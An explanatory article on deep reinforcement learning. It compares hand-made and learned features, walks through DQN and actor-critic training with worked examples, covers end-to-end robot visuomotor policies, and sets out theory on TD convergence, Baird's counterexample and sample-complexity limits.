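# Learned Representations and Hand-Engineered Features in Deep Reinforcement Learning

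## Hand-made features, learned features and the claim about domain knowledge

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, makes a sequence of decisions in an environment and learns by trial and error which actions bring higher numerical rewards. Until the early 2010s, most agents that worked from images or other rich input relied on hand-made features, which are numbers that summarise the input using formulas written by people. Deep reinforcement learning replaces those formulas with a neural network that learns its own features during training. Researchers often say this change greatly reduced the need for domain knowledge, meaning the facts about a particular task that people supply.

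### Agents, rewards and values

The video game Pong illustrates the basic terms of reinforcement learning. Two paddles slide up and down at the edges of the screen, a ball bounces between them, and whoever lets the ball past loses a point. At each step the agent receives an observation (here the screen image), chooses an action (up, down or stay) and receives a reward, a number that scores the immediate result. In Pong the reward is +1 for winning a point, −1 for losing one, and 0 otherwise.

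A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It may fix one action for each situation or give each action a probability. A good policy is one with a high return, which is the sum of all rewards from the present step onward, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a point fifty steps away is worth about 0.6 of an immediate one. Nearly every reward in Pong is zero, and the movement that saves a rally comes well before the point, so an agent that considered only the reward at the next step would have almost nothing to learn from.

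Value functions deal with this delay. The value v(s) is the return that the agent can expect on average from state s if it follows its policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if it first takes action a and then follows its policy. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) points out that Q is convenient because an agent with the best possible Q only has to pick the action with the largest value. The state is everything about the environment that matters for what comes next, but an observation may leave some of this out. For example, a single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is going.

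### The linear value estimate

Exact values are out of reach in most tasks, so the agent has to estimate them. The classic estimate is linear:

v(s) = θ·φ(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + … + θₙφₙ(s)

Each φᵢ(s) is a feature and each θᵢ is its weight. A designer writes the formulas in φ, and learning sets only θ.

Suppose a designer gives a Pong agent two features. One is the constant 1, and the other is d, the vertical distance between ball and paddle as a fraction of the screen's height. Let the weights be 0.5 and −1. With the ball close (d = 0.1) the estimate is 0.4, and with the ball far off (d = 0.8) it is −0.3. Now the ball slips past from d = 0.8 and the agent loses the point. The agent corrects itself with the temporal-difference (TD) error, the gap between its estimate and what followed:

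δ = r + γv(s′) − v(s)

Here s′ is the next state. If the end of the rally counts as the end of the episode, v(s′) is zero and δ = −1 + 0.3 = −0.7. The rule θ ← θ + αδφ(s) then changes each weight in proportion to the error and to that weight's feature. With a step size α of 0.1, the weights become 0.43 and −1.056, and the agent assigns large distances a slightly lower value than before. Learning changed the two weights, but the designer had already decided that distance matters.

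The idea behind these two features is flawed, because they take the same values whether the ball is approaching or flying away, although distance matters much less when it is flying away. Adding a third feature for direction (1 for approaching, 0 for receding) does not fix this, because in a weighted sum it can only shift the estimate by a fixed amount. The designer has to notice that distance and direction interact, and add their product as a feature. Bista (2026) states the general limit in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*: with poor features, the algorithm "cannot recover information that is not represented".

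Giving an agent every feature one can think of can also lead to mistakes. François-Lavet and colleagues illustrate this with a toy world, mostly a 3 × 3 grid, in which vertical position does not affect reward. An agent that receives the vertical position and has little data may act on chance correlations between that position and reward. But removing a feature that distinguishes states with different consequences causes an error that more data cannot correct.

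People worked within these limits for decades. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, from the 1950s, scored board positions with a weighted sum of measures that Samuel had chosen, such as the advantage in pieces, and adjusted the weights as it played. Tile coding, a later technique, depends less on clever formulas. The designer lays several overlapping grids, each slightly shifted, over a few variables such as ball height and paddle height. Every cell is a feature that equals 1 when the current state falls inside it and 0 otherwise. The agent can then value each combination of heights more or less separately, but neighbouring states share cells, so what the agent learns about one also affects its estimates for the others. Nobody has to write the formula for distance, but someone still has to choose the variables, decide how fine the grids should be, and get the ball's height out of the image.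 The review *Representation Learning* (2012) describes feature engineering in general as a use of "human ingenuity and prior knowledge" to compensate for what learning algorithms could not extract from data themselves.

### Why raw pixels defeated earlier methods

The alternative is to give the agent the screen itself. The most direct method is to keep a table with one value for each state and action, but such tables grow very fast. Bista calculates that six variables with twenty settings each, and five actions, need 320 million entries. An Atari frame has 210 × 160 pixels in 128 colours, so the number of possible frames has more than 70,000 digits. Almost none of these frames would occur in play, but a more serious problem is that updating the entry for one frame does not change the entry for a frame that differs by a single pixel.

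A linear value estimate with one weight per pixel generalizes across screens, but it cannot represent the distance between ball and paddle. If the ball and paddle can each be high or low, there are four possible screens. The estimate for each screen is the sum of a contribution from the ball's position and one from the paddle's. Whatever the weights, the two screens where ball and paddle line up therefore have the same combined value as the two where they do not. A useful estimate would give the aligned screens a higher combined value.

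Neural networks with nonlinear layers can express such relations, and *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) recounts early attempts to use them. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program with one hidden layer, reached a superhuman level through self-play, but similar attempts at chess, Go and checkers did less well. Researchers also showed that Q-learning, which learns Q from TD errors, could diverge with a nonlinear estimate. Most of the field then turned to linear estimates, which had better convergence guarantees.

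The deep Q-network (DQN) that Mnih and colleagues trained learned from the screen, using a training procedure that kept these instabilities in check. Its last layer is still a linear estimate. The earlier layers reduce the image to 256 numbers, and the value of each action is a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant. The estimate still has the form θ·φ(s), but training now sets φ as well as θ. In the two-feature agent, anyone can see from the weight of −1.056 that distance lowers the estimate. DQN's weights are harder to interpret because its 256 learned features have no names.

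The representation is the whole set of features that an agent computes from its observations, and the encoder is the group of layers that computes it. Representation learning means finding those features through training instead of writing them by hand. End-to-end learning is the narrower case of training every layer, from observation to action, on one task objective. Some earlier systems learned a representation without learning end to end. They first trained a network to compress and reconstruct images, then learned values from the compressed versions. François-Lavet and colleagues note that training for reconstruction can keep irrelevant detail and discard crucial information that fills only a small part of the image. In Pong, for example, it could discard the ball, which covers only a few pixels.

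### The claim and three ways to read it

Mnih and colleagues gave their network no "game-specific information or hand-designed visual features". It learned from the video, the reward, a signal for the end of the game and the list of possible actions, and they used the same architecture, learning algorithm and settings for seven games. François-Lavet and colleagues write more generally that choosing features was a difficult design issue for earlier methods, and that deep reinforcement learning has succeeded in complicated tasks "with lower prior knowledge". Li (2017) uses the strongest wording, writing in the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* that reliance on domain knowledge is "significantly reduced or even removed". Bista is more guarded, and holds that learned representations reduce manual feature engineering but do not remove the need for careful modelling and evaluation.

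These writers are not all asserting the same thing. Li reasons from automatic feature engineering to domain knowledge in general, and that step is sound only if features were the main route by which domain knowledge got in. It helps to keep three claims apart:

- People write fewer input features. This concerns only the formulas between the observation and the value estimate or policy.
- One design serves many tasks. This concerns how much people must change when they move from one task to the next, and it could hold even for a design that took great effort to build.
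- People supply less knowledge in total. This counts everything they put in, wherever they put it.

The first claim can be true while the third is false. Suppose an engineer deletes the distance feature from the Pong agent, gives it raw pixels, and finds that it learns too slowly. The engineer then adds a small bonus to the reward whenever the paddle is level with the ball. François-Lavet and colleagues describe this practice, called reward shaping, as using prior knowledge to give intermediate rewards for actions that lead toward a desired outcome. The agent now has no hand-made features, but the reward still contains the engineer's knowledge that distance matters.

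### Seven places where domain knowledge can enter

People can build facts about a task into an agent in seven places, and features belong to the first. The last column of the table shows the choices Mnih and colleagues made for their Atari agent.

| Entry point | What people decide | The 2013 Atari agent |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | What the agent receives, and in what form | Greyscale images of 84 × 84 pixels, four frames at a time |
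| Actions | Which moves exist, and how often the agent chooses | 4 to 18 actions, depending on the game; one choice every few frames |
| Architecture | The layers and their connections | Convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image |
| Reward | What counts as success | The change in score, with every gain set to +1 and every loss to −1 |
| Simulator | The world in which the agent practises, and when an episode ends | An Atari emulator |
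| Data | The experience from which the agent learns | 10 million frames of its own play |
| Tuning | Learning rate, exploration schedule and similar settings | One group of settings for all seven games |

Few of these entries are facts about Pong. Four frames make motion visible, which helps in almost any video game. The final crop to a square was needed because the image-processing software required square input. Mnih and colleagues fixed the size of rewards so that one learning rate would suit several games, although this meant the agent could no longer tell a large reward from a small one. A trick from the later version of DQN is closer to knowledge of games. François-Lavet and colleagues report that training can treat the loss of one life as the end of the episode, so that the agent learns to avoid it.

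By this count the Atari agent needed little domain knowledge, but Atari games are a favourable case because their makers had already supplied a score, a short list of legal moves and a world that takes little computation to simulate. Robots come with none of these. In *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL*, Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024) argue that the main bottleneck in robot learning is the human work of designing observations, actions, rewards and simulation dynamics, which are four of the seven entry points. They add that most practitioners adjust these and leave the learning algorithm alone. This is a position paper, so its claims are practitioners' judgements rather than measurements. Some experimental support comes from a study of locomotion tasks cited in *A General Approach of Automated Environment Design* (2025), a paper on electricity grid control. In that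 study, control frequency, the rule for ending an episode and the choice of action space all significantly influenced training.

### What would count as evidence

We can partly check whether people write fewer input features by looking at what goes into the network. Finding out whether learned features work as well takes experiments that run hand-made and learned features on the same games. Such comparisons should distinguish hand-made features designed for one game from those designed for general use. Mnih and colleagues mention earlier Atari agents that combined linear estimates with generic visual features, which people had written but not for any one game.

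The claim that one design serves many tasks needs evidence from the same architecture and settings used across many different tasks. Seven Atari games provide some evidence, but all seven have a screen, a joystick and a score. Training also starts from random weights for each game, so the design carries over between games but the learned features do not. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a book on game-playing programs, orders the field's methods from those that need domain-specific heuristics to those that can learn features in many domains. That ordering supports the claim about generality but does not show how much work each new domain requires.

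The claim about total domain knowledge is the hardest to test because there is no common unit for measuring different kinds of knowledge, such as a reward bonus and a cropped image. Ablations and detailed accounts of working systems come closest to testing it. In an ablation, researchers remove one component, such as human game records or a shaped reward, and measure how performance changes. This shows whether the component was necessary, but not how much effort it required. Detailed accounts record what engineers had to specify, but seldom show what the agent could have done without it.

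## How an agent learns features from reward

The two-feature Pong agent learned by adjusting two weights, while its features stayed fixed. A deep Q-network (DQN) also has to learn its features, and it uses the same kind of TD error to do so. The network processes the screen to choose an action, and corrections based on the reward then pass back through the network to every weight.

### From the screen to action values

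Mnih and colleagues shrank each greyscale Atari frame to 110 × 84 pixels, then cropped it to an 84 × 84 square that roughly covers the playing area. A stack of four squares gives 28,224 input numbers. The agent chose a new action only on every fourth frame and repeated the old one in between, which let it play about four times as many games for the same computation. In Space Invaders, this interval made the blinking lasers invisible, so the researchers used an interval of three, the only setting that differed between the seven games. Later experiments replaced some of these preprocessing choices with more general components.

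The network's first layer has 16 filters, each a small grid of weights that covers 8 × 8 pixels and is four frames deep. The network places a filter over a patch of the input, multiplies each pixel by the matching weight, and adds up the results and a constant. If the sum is negative, the network replaces it with zero, an operation called ReLU. It then moves the filter four pixels along and repeats the calculation, until it has a 20 × 20 map of how strongly each patch matches the filter. A second layer applies 32 smaller filters to these maps. A third layer combines the second layer's outputs into the 256 features that feed the linear output layer.

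Without ReLU, the stacked weighted sums would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, which cannot represent the vertical distance between ball and paddle. Two ReLU units are enough to compute this distance exactly: ReLU(b − p) + ReLU(p − b), where b is the ball's height and p is the paddle's.

DQN computes the Q-values of all actions in one pass, whereas some earlier networks took the action as an input and needed a separate pass for each one. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, but with probability ε it acts at random so that it also tries actions whose current Q-values are low. In the 2013 experiments, ε fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames.

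### What weight sharing assumes

Each filter uses the same weights everywhere on the screen, so the first layer needs only 4,096 weights, not counting biases. A layer with a separate weight from every input to each of the same 6,400 outputs would need about 181 million. François-Lavet and colleagues describe a convolutional layer as an ordinary layer in which many weights are fixed at zero and others are shared. Fixing weights at zero relies on the assumption that useful patterns are made of pixels close together, and sharing the others relies on the assumption that a pattern worth detecting in one place is worth detecting everywhere.

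These assumptions are an inductive bias, a part of the design that makes a learner favour some solutions before it has seen any data. They suit video games, where the same ball can appear all over the screen, because what the network learns about the ball in the top left corner also helps it detect the ball at the bottom right. They are less helpful when an object's meaning depends on its position. In Pong, a vertical bar on one side of the screen is the agent's paddle, and a similar bar on the other side is the opponent's. DQN can still learn the difference because its third layer, which holds more than 97 per cent of the network's weights, has a separate weight for each position in the maps.

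### From the reward to an error

After each action, the agent stores a record of what it saw, what it did, what reward it received and what it saw next. This replay memory holds the most recent million frames. For each update the algorithm draws 32 records at random and calculates a target for each:

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻)

The maximum is over the possible next actions a′, and y is r if the game ended. The network's weights are θ, and θ⁻ is an older copy of them. The loss is the squared TD error, (y − Q(s, a; θ))².

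Replay addresses two problems. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a network trained on them in order would see almost the same example many times in a row. The agent's behaviour also determines what data it collects. Mnih and colleagues give the example of an agent that rates moving left as its best action. Its data come mostly from the left-hand side until it rates moving right higher, and then they come mostly from the right. Replay trains the network on random samples from a long memory, which averages over many past behaviours and lets the agent use each record more than once.

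The older copy θ⁻ is called the target network. In the 2013 algorithm, the same weights produced both the estimate and the target, so an update that raised the value of one screen could also raise the value of the similar screen that followed, which would raise the target. François-Lavet and colleagues explain that the later version of DQN keeps θ⁻ frozen for a fixed number of updates and then replaces it with the current weights.

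Both devices reflect general knowledge about training networks and contain no facts about any game. Neither is essential. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) proves that regularisation such as layer normalisation, which rescales the activations within each layer, can make TD learning converge without them. Its algorithm, PQN, gathers data from many copies of a game in parallel and was competitive on Atari with Rainbow, a DQN that combines several improvements. Other researchers are still refining the target network, and *Memory Merge DQN* (2026) builds it by merging several recent copies of the weights.

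With the target held constant, each update changes the weights as follows:

θ ← θ + α(y − Q(s, a; θ))∇Q(s, a; θ)

The gradient ∇Q gives the rate at which Q changes as each weight increases. Backpropagation computes it with the chain rule, starting at the output and working back one layer at a time. A shared filter weight receives the sum of the corrections from every position where the filter was applied. A single error, for one action on one screen, is thus used to adjust weights in all the layers.

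### One update by hand

For example, suppose a network has one hidden unit and two inputs, the heights of the ball and the paddle as fractions of the screen. If the ball is at 0.6 and the paddle at 0.2, then x = (0.6, 0.2). With hidden weights w = (1, −1), the feature is h = ReLU(w·x) = 0.4, the height of the ball above the paddle. If the output weight v is 0.5, the network estimates Q = 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for the action the agent takes.

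The ball now goes past the opponent and the agent wins the point. If the episode ends there, the target is 1 and the TD error is 0.8. Increasing v slightly would change Q at a rate of h = 0.4. For w the rates are v times the inputs, or (0.3, 0.1). With a step size of 0.1:

- v becomes 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.532
- w₁ becomes 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 1.024
- w₂ becomes −1 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.1 = −0.992

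On the same screen, h is now 0.416 and Q is about 0.221. If a designer had fixed h by hand, only v would have changed, and Q would have risen to about 0.213.

The update's change to the feature matters more than the rise, which a larger step size could have produced with a fixed feature. Before the update, h was zero whenever the ball and paddle were level. Now, when both are at a height of 0.5, h is 0.016. The feature no longer measures exactly how far the ball is above the paddle, and after thousands of such updates it may measure something quite different.

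The correction to w is proportional to v, so the reward changes a feature only to the extent that the output layer already uses it. A feature with an output weight of zero would not change. If the ball had been below the paddle, ReLU would have returned zero and neither v nor w would have changed, whatever the reward.

The update also raised the network's estimate for screens with a large gap between ball and paddle. That gap probably had nothing to do with winning the point, because the ball was at the opponent's end. Only experience of other screens can correct the estimate.

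### Why reward is a weak teacher

A network that learns to classify photographs usually gets a correct label for each one, and the labels stay the same throughout training. Reward gives much less guidance. Mnih and colleagues describe it as often sparse, noisy and delayed, sometimes by thousands of time steps. Most frames of Pong bring no reward, so their targets consist entirely of the network's own estimate for the next screen, which is close to arbitrary early in training. When the agent wins a point, the reward first changes the estimate for the end of the rally, and it takes many updates to reach the estimates for earlier screens. François-Lavet and colleagues note that targets covering several steps of actual reward can speed this up.

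The targets also change during training, because they depend on the network's own estimates. Freezing θ⁻ slows this change but does not stop it. Taking the maximum over actions biases the targets upward, because when estimates contain errors, the largest is often too high. Training on these targets carries the overestimate back to the value of the previous screen.

The features affect which data the agent collects. An agent that usually loses rallies within seconds rarely sees a long one, so its features get little training on the situations that better play would bring. Small changes in the weights can also change which states the agent visits. Mnih and colleagues found that their agents' scores fluctuated heavily during training, so they also tracked the average predicted Q on a fixed set of screens. This average rose smoothly, and none of their runs diverged, although no theory guaranteed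 this. The smooth curves are good evidence of stable training but weaker evidence of better play, because overestimation also raises predicted Q.

One common response is to add auxiliary objectives, which are extra losses that shape the features more directly.

### Features without names

The DQN loss depends on the features only through Q, so two networks that compute the same Q have the same loss, even if only one has features that people would recognise. Suppose one network has the features b and p, the heights of the ball and paddle, with output weights 1 and −1. Another has the features 2b + p and b + 2p, which have no obvious names, with the same output weights. Both compute b − p, so their losses are identical on every screen, however much reward data is collected.

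Sensible outputs are therefore weak evidence about individual features. Mnih and colleagues plotted the predicted value during part of the submarine game Seaquest. The value jumped when an enemy appeared, peaked as the agent's torpedo was about to hit, and fell back once the enemy was gone. The network was clearly responding to the enemy and the torpedo, but it may not have had a feature for either, because the information could have been spread across many features.

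### Training the encoder through a policy

Policy-gradient methods train the same kind of encoder without choosing actions by their Q-values. The network outputs a probability π(a|s) for each action, and training makes an action more likely if it led to a better return than expected:

θ ← θ + αA∇log π(a|s)

The advantage, A, is the return minus the return the agent expected. Suppose the agent chose "up" with probability 0.5 and A is 0.8. With the usual softmax output, which turns scores into probabilities, the correction to the score for "up" is 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. Backpropagation carries this correction into the earlier layers, as it did the TD error.

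Many agents learn a policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic) together, using the value to estimate the advantage. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduced A3C, an influential method of this kind. It typically used one convolutional network with two outputs that shared every layer below them. The version described in *Reinforcement Learning through Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic on a GPU* (2016) has the same filter sizes and 256 units as the 2013 DQN, so the encoder stayed almost unchanged under a new learning rule.

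However, even with one task and one reward, the learned features can depend on which output they are trained to support. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined actors and critics with separate encoders and found that they specialised in different information about the same environment. Actors benefited from training that favoured information common to all levels of a game, while the critic influenced which data the agent collected.

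### Robot policies from camera images

Levine, Finn and colleagues (2015) applied this approach to a real robot early on, in *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*. Their network received a camera image, along with the positions and velocities of the robot's joints and gripper, and output the torques for the seven joints of one arm. The robot learned to hang a coat hanger on a rack, insert a block into a shape-sorting cube, fit the claw of a toy hammer under a nail, and screw a cap onto a bottle.

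The network learned its visual features, but its architecture restricted their form. After three convolutional layers, it reduced each of 32 feature maps to a single point, the average image position weighted by how strongly the map responded at each position. This design assumes that each feature is always visible and appears only once. In a test of locating the target object, the average error was 1.3 cm, compared with 4.75 cm when an ordinary fully connected layer replaced the points.

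The training method, guided policy search, trained the network by supervised learning instead of a plain policy gradient. Simple controllers first learned the task from particular starting situations, one for each controller, using a cost function that mainly penalised the distance between points on the gripper and their target positions. The network then learned to produce the controllers' actions from what the robot could observe. The two stages alternated, which kept the controllers close to what the network could reproduce. The encoder therefore had an action to imitate at every time step and did not depend on an occasional reward.

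Unlike the finished policy, the controllers received the full state, including the position of the target object. Levine and colleagues typically knew this position because the robot held the object in its other gripper. They covered that arm with cloth so that the network could not use the arm's appearance to infer where the object was. They acknowledge that the need for full state information limits the method, and that tasks with freely moving objects would require something like motion capture.

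The encoder was also pretrained. Its first-layer filters came from a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The researchers then trained the convolutional layers to predict the target object's position, using about 1,000 images that the robot collected and labelled automatically. The controllers also practised separately before the researchers trained the whole network end to end. The final policies needed 156 to 288 trials per task, not counting the images the robot collected.

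Levine and colleagues compared end-to-end training with two alternatives. One kept the position-trained visual features fixed and trained only the later layers. The other passed on only the predicted position of the object, as a conventional modular system would. The table shows the percentage of successful trials, first for object positions used in training and then for new ones.

| Task | End-to-end | Fixed visual features | Predicted position only |
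|---|---|---|---|
| Coat hanger | 100 / 100 | 88.9 / 87.5 | 55.6 / 58.3 |
| Shape-sorting cube | 96.3 / 91.7 | 70.4 / 83.3 | 0 / 0 |
| Toy hammer | 91.1 / 86.7 | 62.2 / 75.0 | 8.9 / 18.3 |
| Bottle cap | 88.9 / 83.3 | 55.6 / 58.3 | not reported |

End-to-end training did best on every task, though some of the gaps are based on few trials. For new bottle positions, it succeeded in ten out of twelve trials, compared with seven. In the last column, the predicted object position was off by about a centimetre, and many of the tasks allowed errors of only a few millimetres. The poor results there do not show that object position was the wrong thing to compute, since the controllers that taught the network relied on it.

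End-to-end training also put more of the network's points on the target object and the robot's arm, and fewer on the background. In the bottle task, the network trained only to predict position had points on the bottle's right edge, while the end-to-end policy had points on both sides of the bottle and one on the cap.

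## What theory proves about features

The robot experiments show that learned features can work well on particular tasks. Theorems about features cover whole classes of tasks, but most assume that the features stay fixed while the agent learns.

The simplest result concerns aliasing, where different states have identical features. Suppose an agent visits two such states equally often, and their true values are 0 and 1. Any estimate computed from the features, linear or not, gives both states the same value c. The average squared error, (c² + (1 − c)²)/2, is lowest at c = 0.5, where the estimate is wrong by 0.5 in each state. More data cannot reduce this error. The two-feature Pong agent had the same problem because it could not tell approaching balls from receding ones.

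### A guarantee for fixed linear features

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that TD learning with fixed linear features settles on an estimate whose error is at most a known multiple of the smallest error the features allow. The main conditions are:

- The agent follows one fixed policy and learns from states in the order it visits them.
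- Under that policy, the agent keeps returning to every state, so each state has a long-run visiting frequency.
- No feature is a weighted sum of the others.
- The step sizes shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite while the sum of their squares is finite.

The weights then converge with probability 1, and the final estimate satisfies

error of TD ≤ (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ) × smallest possible error

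Both errors are root-mean-square, with more weight on states the agent visits more often. λ, which ranges from 0 to 1, controls how much of the target comes from actual rewards. At λ = 0 the target is one reward plus the estimate for the next state, as in the Pong example, and at λ = 1 it contains only actual rewards.

At λ = 0 and γ = 0.99, the factor is 1/(1 − γ) = 100, because an error in one estimate is multiplied by 0.99 when it enters the target for the previous state, and 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. If the smallest possible error is 0.5, as in the aliasing example, the theorem allows TD an error of 50, even though the true values are 0 and 1. A footnote gives a tighter factor, which at λ = 0 is 1/√(1 − γ²), or about 7.1, and still allows an error of 3.5. The bound is useful only when the features are already good. If the smallest possible error is 0.01, the tighter bound guarantees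 an error of at most 0.07, and if the features can represent the values exactly, it guarantees no error. At λ = 1 the factor is 1, but Tsitsiklis and Van Roy cite experiments in which lower values of λ learned faster.

The proof compares any two sets of value estimates. Replacing every estimate with its expected target reduces the distance between the two sets to at most γ times what it was. Fitting both results with the available features cannot increase that distance, provided that the fit and the distance weight states by the same visiting frequencies. Repeating these two steps therefore leads to the same final estimates from any starting point, but they equal the true values only if the features can represent those values.

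In *Finite Sample Analysis of Linear Temporal Difference Learning with Arbitrary Features*, Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2025) proved the first convergence rates that allow redundant features, although the weights may then approach a set of solutions instead of a single point. This result is relevant to deep networks because later experiments showed that their features can become redundant during training.

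### Baird's counterexample

The proof fails when the visiting frequencies come from a different policy. Baird (1995), in *Residual Algorithms*, gave the best-known example. In the usual textbook version there are seven states and every reward is zero, so all the true values are zero. The agent evaluates a policy that always moves to the seventh state, using data from another policy that visits all seven states equally often. The estimates are:

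- 2wᵢ + w₈ for each of the first six states (i = 1 to 6)
- w₇ + 2w₈ for the seventh state

Setting all the weights to zero would give the correct values. Suppose w₇ starts at 10 and the other weights at 1, with γ = 0.99. The first six estimates are 3 and the seventh is 12. The TD error is 0.99 × 12 − 3 = 8.88 for each of the first six states and 0.99 × 12 − 12 = −0.12 for the seventh. After one update for every state, with a step size of 0.01, the shared weight w₈ has risen from 1 to 1.53, because the updates for six states raised it and only one lowered it. The estimates are now about 3.89 and 13.06, and the TD error for the first six states has grown to 9.04. Further updates make the estimates grow without limit.

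An agent that followed the policy it was evaluating would stay in the seventh state, where every update lowers the estimate. More generally, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that whenever an agent samples states with frequencies that differ from those of the policy it evaluates, TD diverges for some environment and some linear estimate.

Learning can diverge when it combines function approximation, bootstrapping (training an estimate towards a target that contains another estimate) and off-policy data (experience from a policy other than the one being evaluated). Researchers call this combination the "deadly triad". DQN uses all three, and its data is off-policy because its replay memory holds the actions of many past policies. Its stable Atari runs showed that divergence is not inevitable. Later algorithms called gradient-TD methods remove the divergence on Baird's example, but Yao (2023) notes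 in *Baird Counterexample is Solved* that they converge very slowly there.

Nonlinear value estimates can diverge even with on-policy data. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy built an example with three states, no rewards and one adjustable weight. As the weight grows, the three estimates spiral away from the correct values. Each set of targets is closer to the correct values than the current estimates are, but the point on the spiral nearest those targets is further out, so each update moves the estimates further away. They called the example somewhat contrived and left open whether neural networks could behave this way.

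### Good features can still leave learning slow

Convergence does not limit how much experience an agent needs to find a good policy. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) showed in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that the amount can be enormous even with good features. Their basic example is a tree in which the agent goes left or right at each step. One state in the bottom row gives a reward of 1, and every other state gives nothing. A tree with 20 steps has about a million bottom states, and the agent can do little better than try them one by one.

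Du and colleagues then gave each state a random feature vector of length 1. If the vectors have enough entries, any two are almost perpendicular, so their dot product is within a small error ε of zero. The number of entries needed grows only in proportion to the number of levels divided by ε². If the weights for each level equal the feature vector of the state on the winning path, the estimate is 1 for that state and within ε of 0 for all others at that level. The features can therefore express nearly correct values, but the agent cannot find the right weights without first finding the reward.

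One theorem covers features that can approximate the Q-function of every policy. If the approximation error exceeds roughly √(H/d), where H is the number of steps and d the number of features, there are environments in which the number of attempts an agent needs grows exponentially with H. This holds even if the agent knows the environment's whole tree of states and doesn't know only where the reward is.

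Features that express the best policy perfectly may not help either. In the tree, a single feature, +1 for left and −1 for right, is enough. The sign of one weight per level then gives the correct turn, but the agent still has about a million combinations of signs to try. An agent that could watch an expert would need far fewer samples, because each demonstration shows the correct turn at every level. A small reward for each correct turn would also help, since the agent could then learn one turn at a time. In both cases, people supply the missing knowledge through the data or the reward instead of the features.

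The slight inaccuracy of the features in the value-function example matters because an earlier algorithm by Wen and Van Roy learns efficiently in a fully deterministic environment if the features represent the best Q-function exactly. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, proved that exact features are not enough when rewards are random, even for a planner that can query a simulator at any state and action.

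Their construction has a huge number of actions with nearly perpendicular features, and one action is best everywhere. At the first step, this action is better than the others by at least 1/4, but the differences among outcomes at the last step are so small that randomness in the rewards hides them. The planner can either test the actions one by one, which takes exponentially many queries in d, or measure the tiny differences at the last step, which takes exponentially many in H.

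These results rule out any general argument that good features alone make learning efficient. They are worst-case results, though, so Atari games and robot tasks may not be this hard.

### Low-rank decision processes

Efficient learning becomes possible when the features also describe how the environment changes. In a low-rank decision process, the probability of each next state has the form

P(s′|s, a) = φ(s, a)·ψ(s′)

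Here φ gives d features for each state and action, and ψ gives d numbers for each next state. The expected value of the next state is then

Σ P(s′|s, a)v(s′) = φ(s, a)·Σ ψ(s′)v(s′)

The sum on the right does not depend on s or a, so it acts as a fixed list of d weights. If the expected reward is also linear in φ, the Q-function of every policy is linear in φ, and so is the expected target computed from any estimate. Du and colleagues cite algorithms that use this structure when φ is known. The number of samples these algorithms need grows only polynomially, for example with the square or cube of d and H.

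An agent can also learn φ. Agarwal and colleagues (2020) and Uehara and colleagues (2022) gave algorithms that choose φ from a set of candidate encoders. The number of samples they need is polynomial in d, the number of actions and the horizon, and logarithmic in the number of candidates. However, the candidates must include a correct encoder, and the algorithms must be able to find the best fit among them. Neither condition is easy to check for a deep network.

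The tree does not have low rank, because every move leads to a different state. The random features approximate each transition probability to within ε, but across a million possible next states these errors can add up to a large total. Du and colleagues note that efficient learning is possible again if the total error over all next states is small.

### What a representation can safely discard

A representation can fail by keeping too much as well as too little. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a good representation should ignore noise and distractions and place states close together only if their values are similar. The bisimulation metric gives a precise version of this idea. It defines the distance between states s and t as

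d(s, t) = maxₐ [ |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γW(P(·|s, a), P(·|t, a)) ]

The first term is the difference in expected reward. The second uses the Wasserstein distance W, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution over next states into the other. W measures that movement with d itself, so the definition is circular, but applying it repeatedly from d = 0 converges to a single answer because γ is less than 1.

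The metric limits how far the values of two states can differ under the best policy:

|v*(s) − v*(t)| ≤ d(s, t)

If every action gives rewards that differ by 0.1 between two states and then leads to the same next state, the distance between the two states is 0.1. If the difference continues at every later step, whatever the agent does, the distance is 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. Two states whose values under the best policy are 0 and 1 must be at least 1 apart, so an encoder that merged only states at distance zero would keep them separate and avoid the aliasing error.

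Suppose the background of Pong contains a moving pattern that never affects play. Two screens that differ only in the pattern have a distance of zero, because every action gives the same rewards and leads to equivalent screens. An encoder that merges only such screens discards nothing needed to predict current or future rewards.

Which details are irrelevant to reward depends on the reward that people wrote. If a delivery robot's reward counts only parcels, the metric treats a vase in its path as irrelevant unless breaking it affects later deliveries. The metric can also preserve distinctions that a good policy doesn't need, because it compares all actions, including bad ones that the agent would never choose. The agent also has to estimate distances from experience. Until it has received a reward, every estimated distance is zero, and an encoder trained only on those distances could give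 every screen the same representation.

### From fixed features to deep networks

Recent work has begun to prove results about features that change during training. *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* (2026) gives guarantees for ReLU networks trained with actual TD updates on a limited number of samples. It shows how an imperfect estimate of later rewards can produce informative features for earlier stages that have no reward of their own, such as most Pong screens. The paper also cites a 2023 proof of fast convergence that assumes the network can represent the correct values, starts close to a solution and learns from replay data with a fixed distribution. DQN does not meet the last assumption, because its replay data change as the policy that generates them improves.

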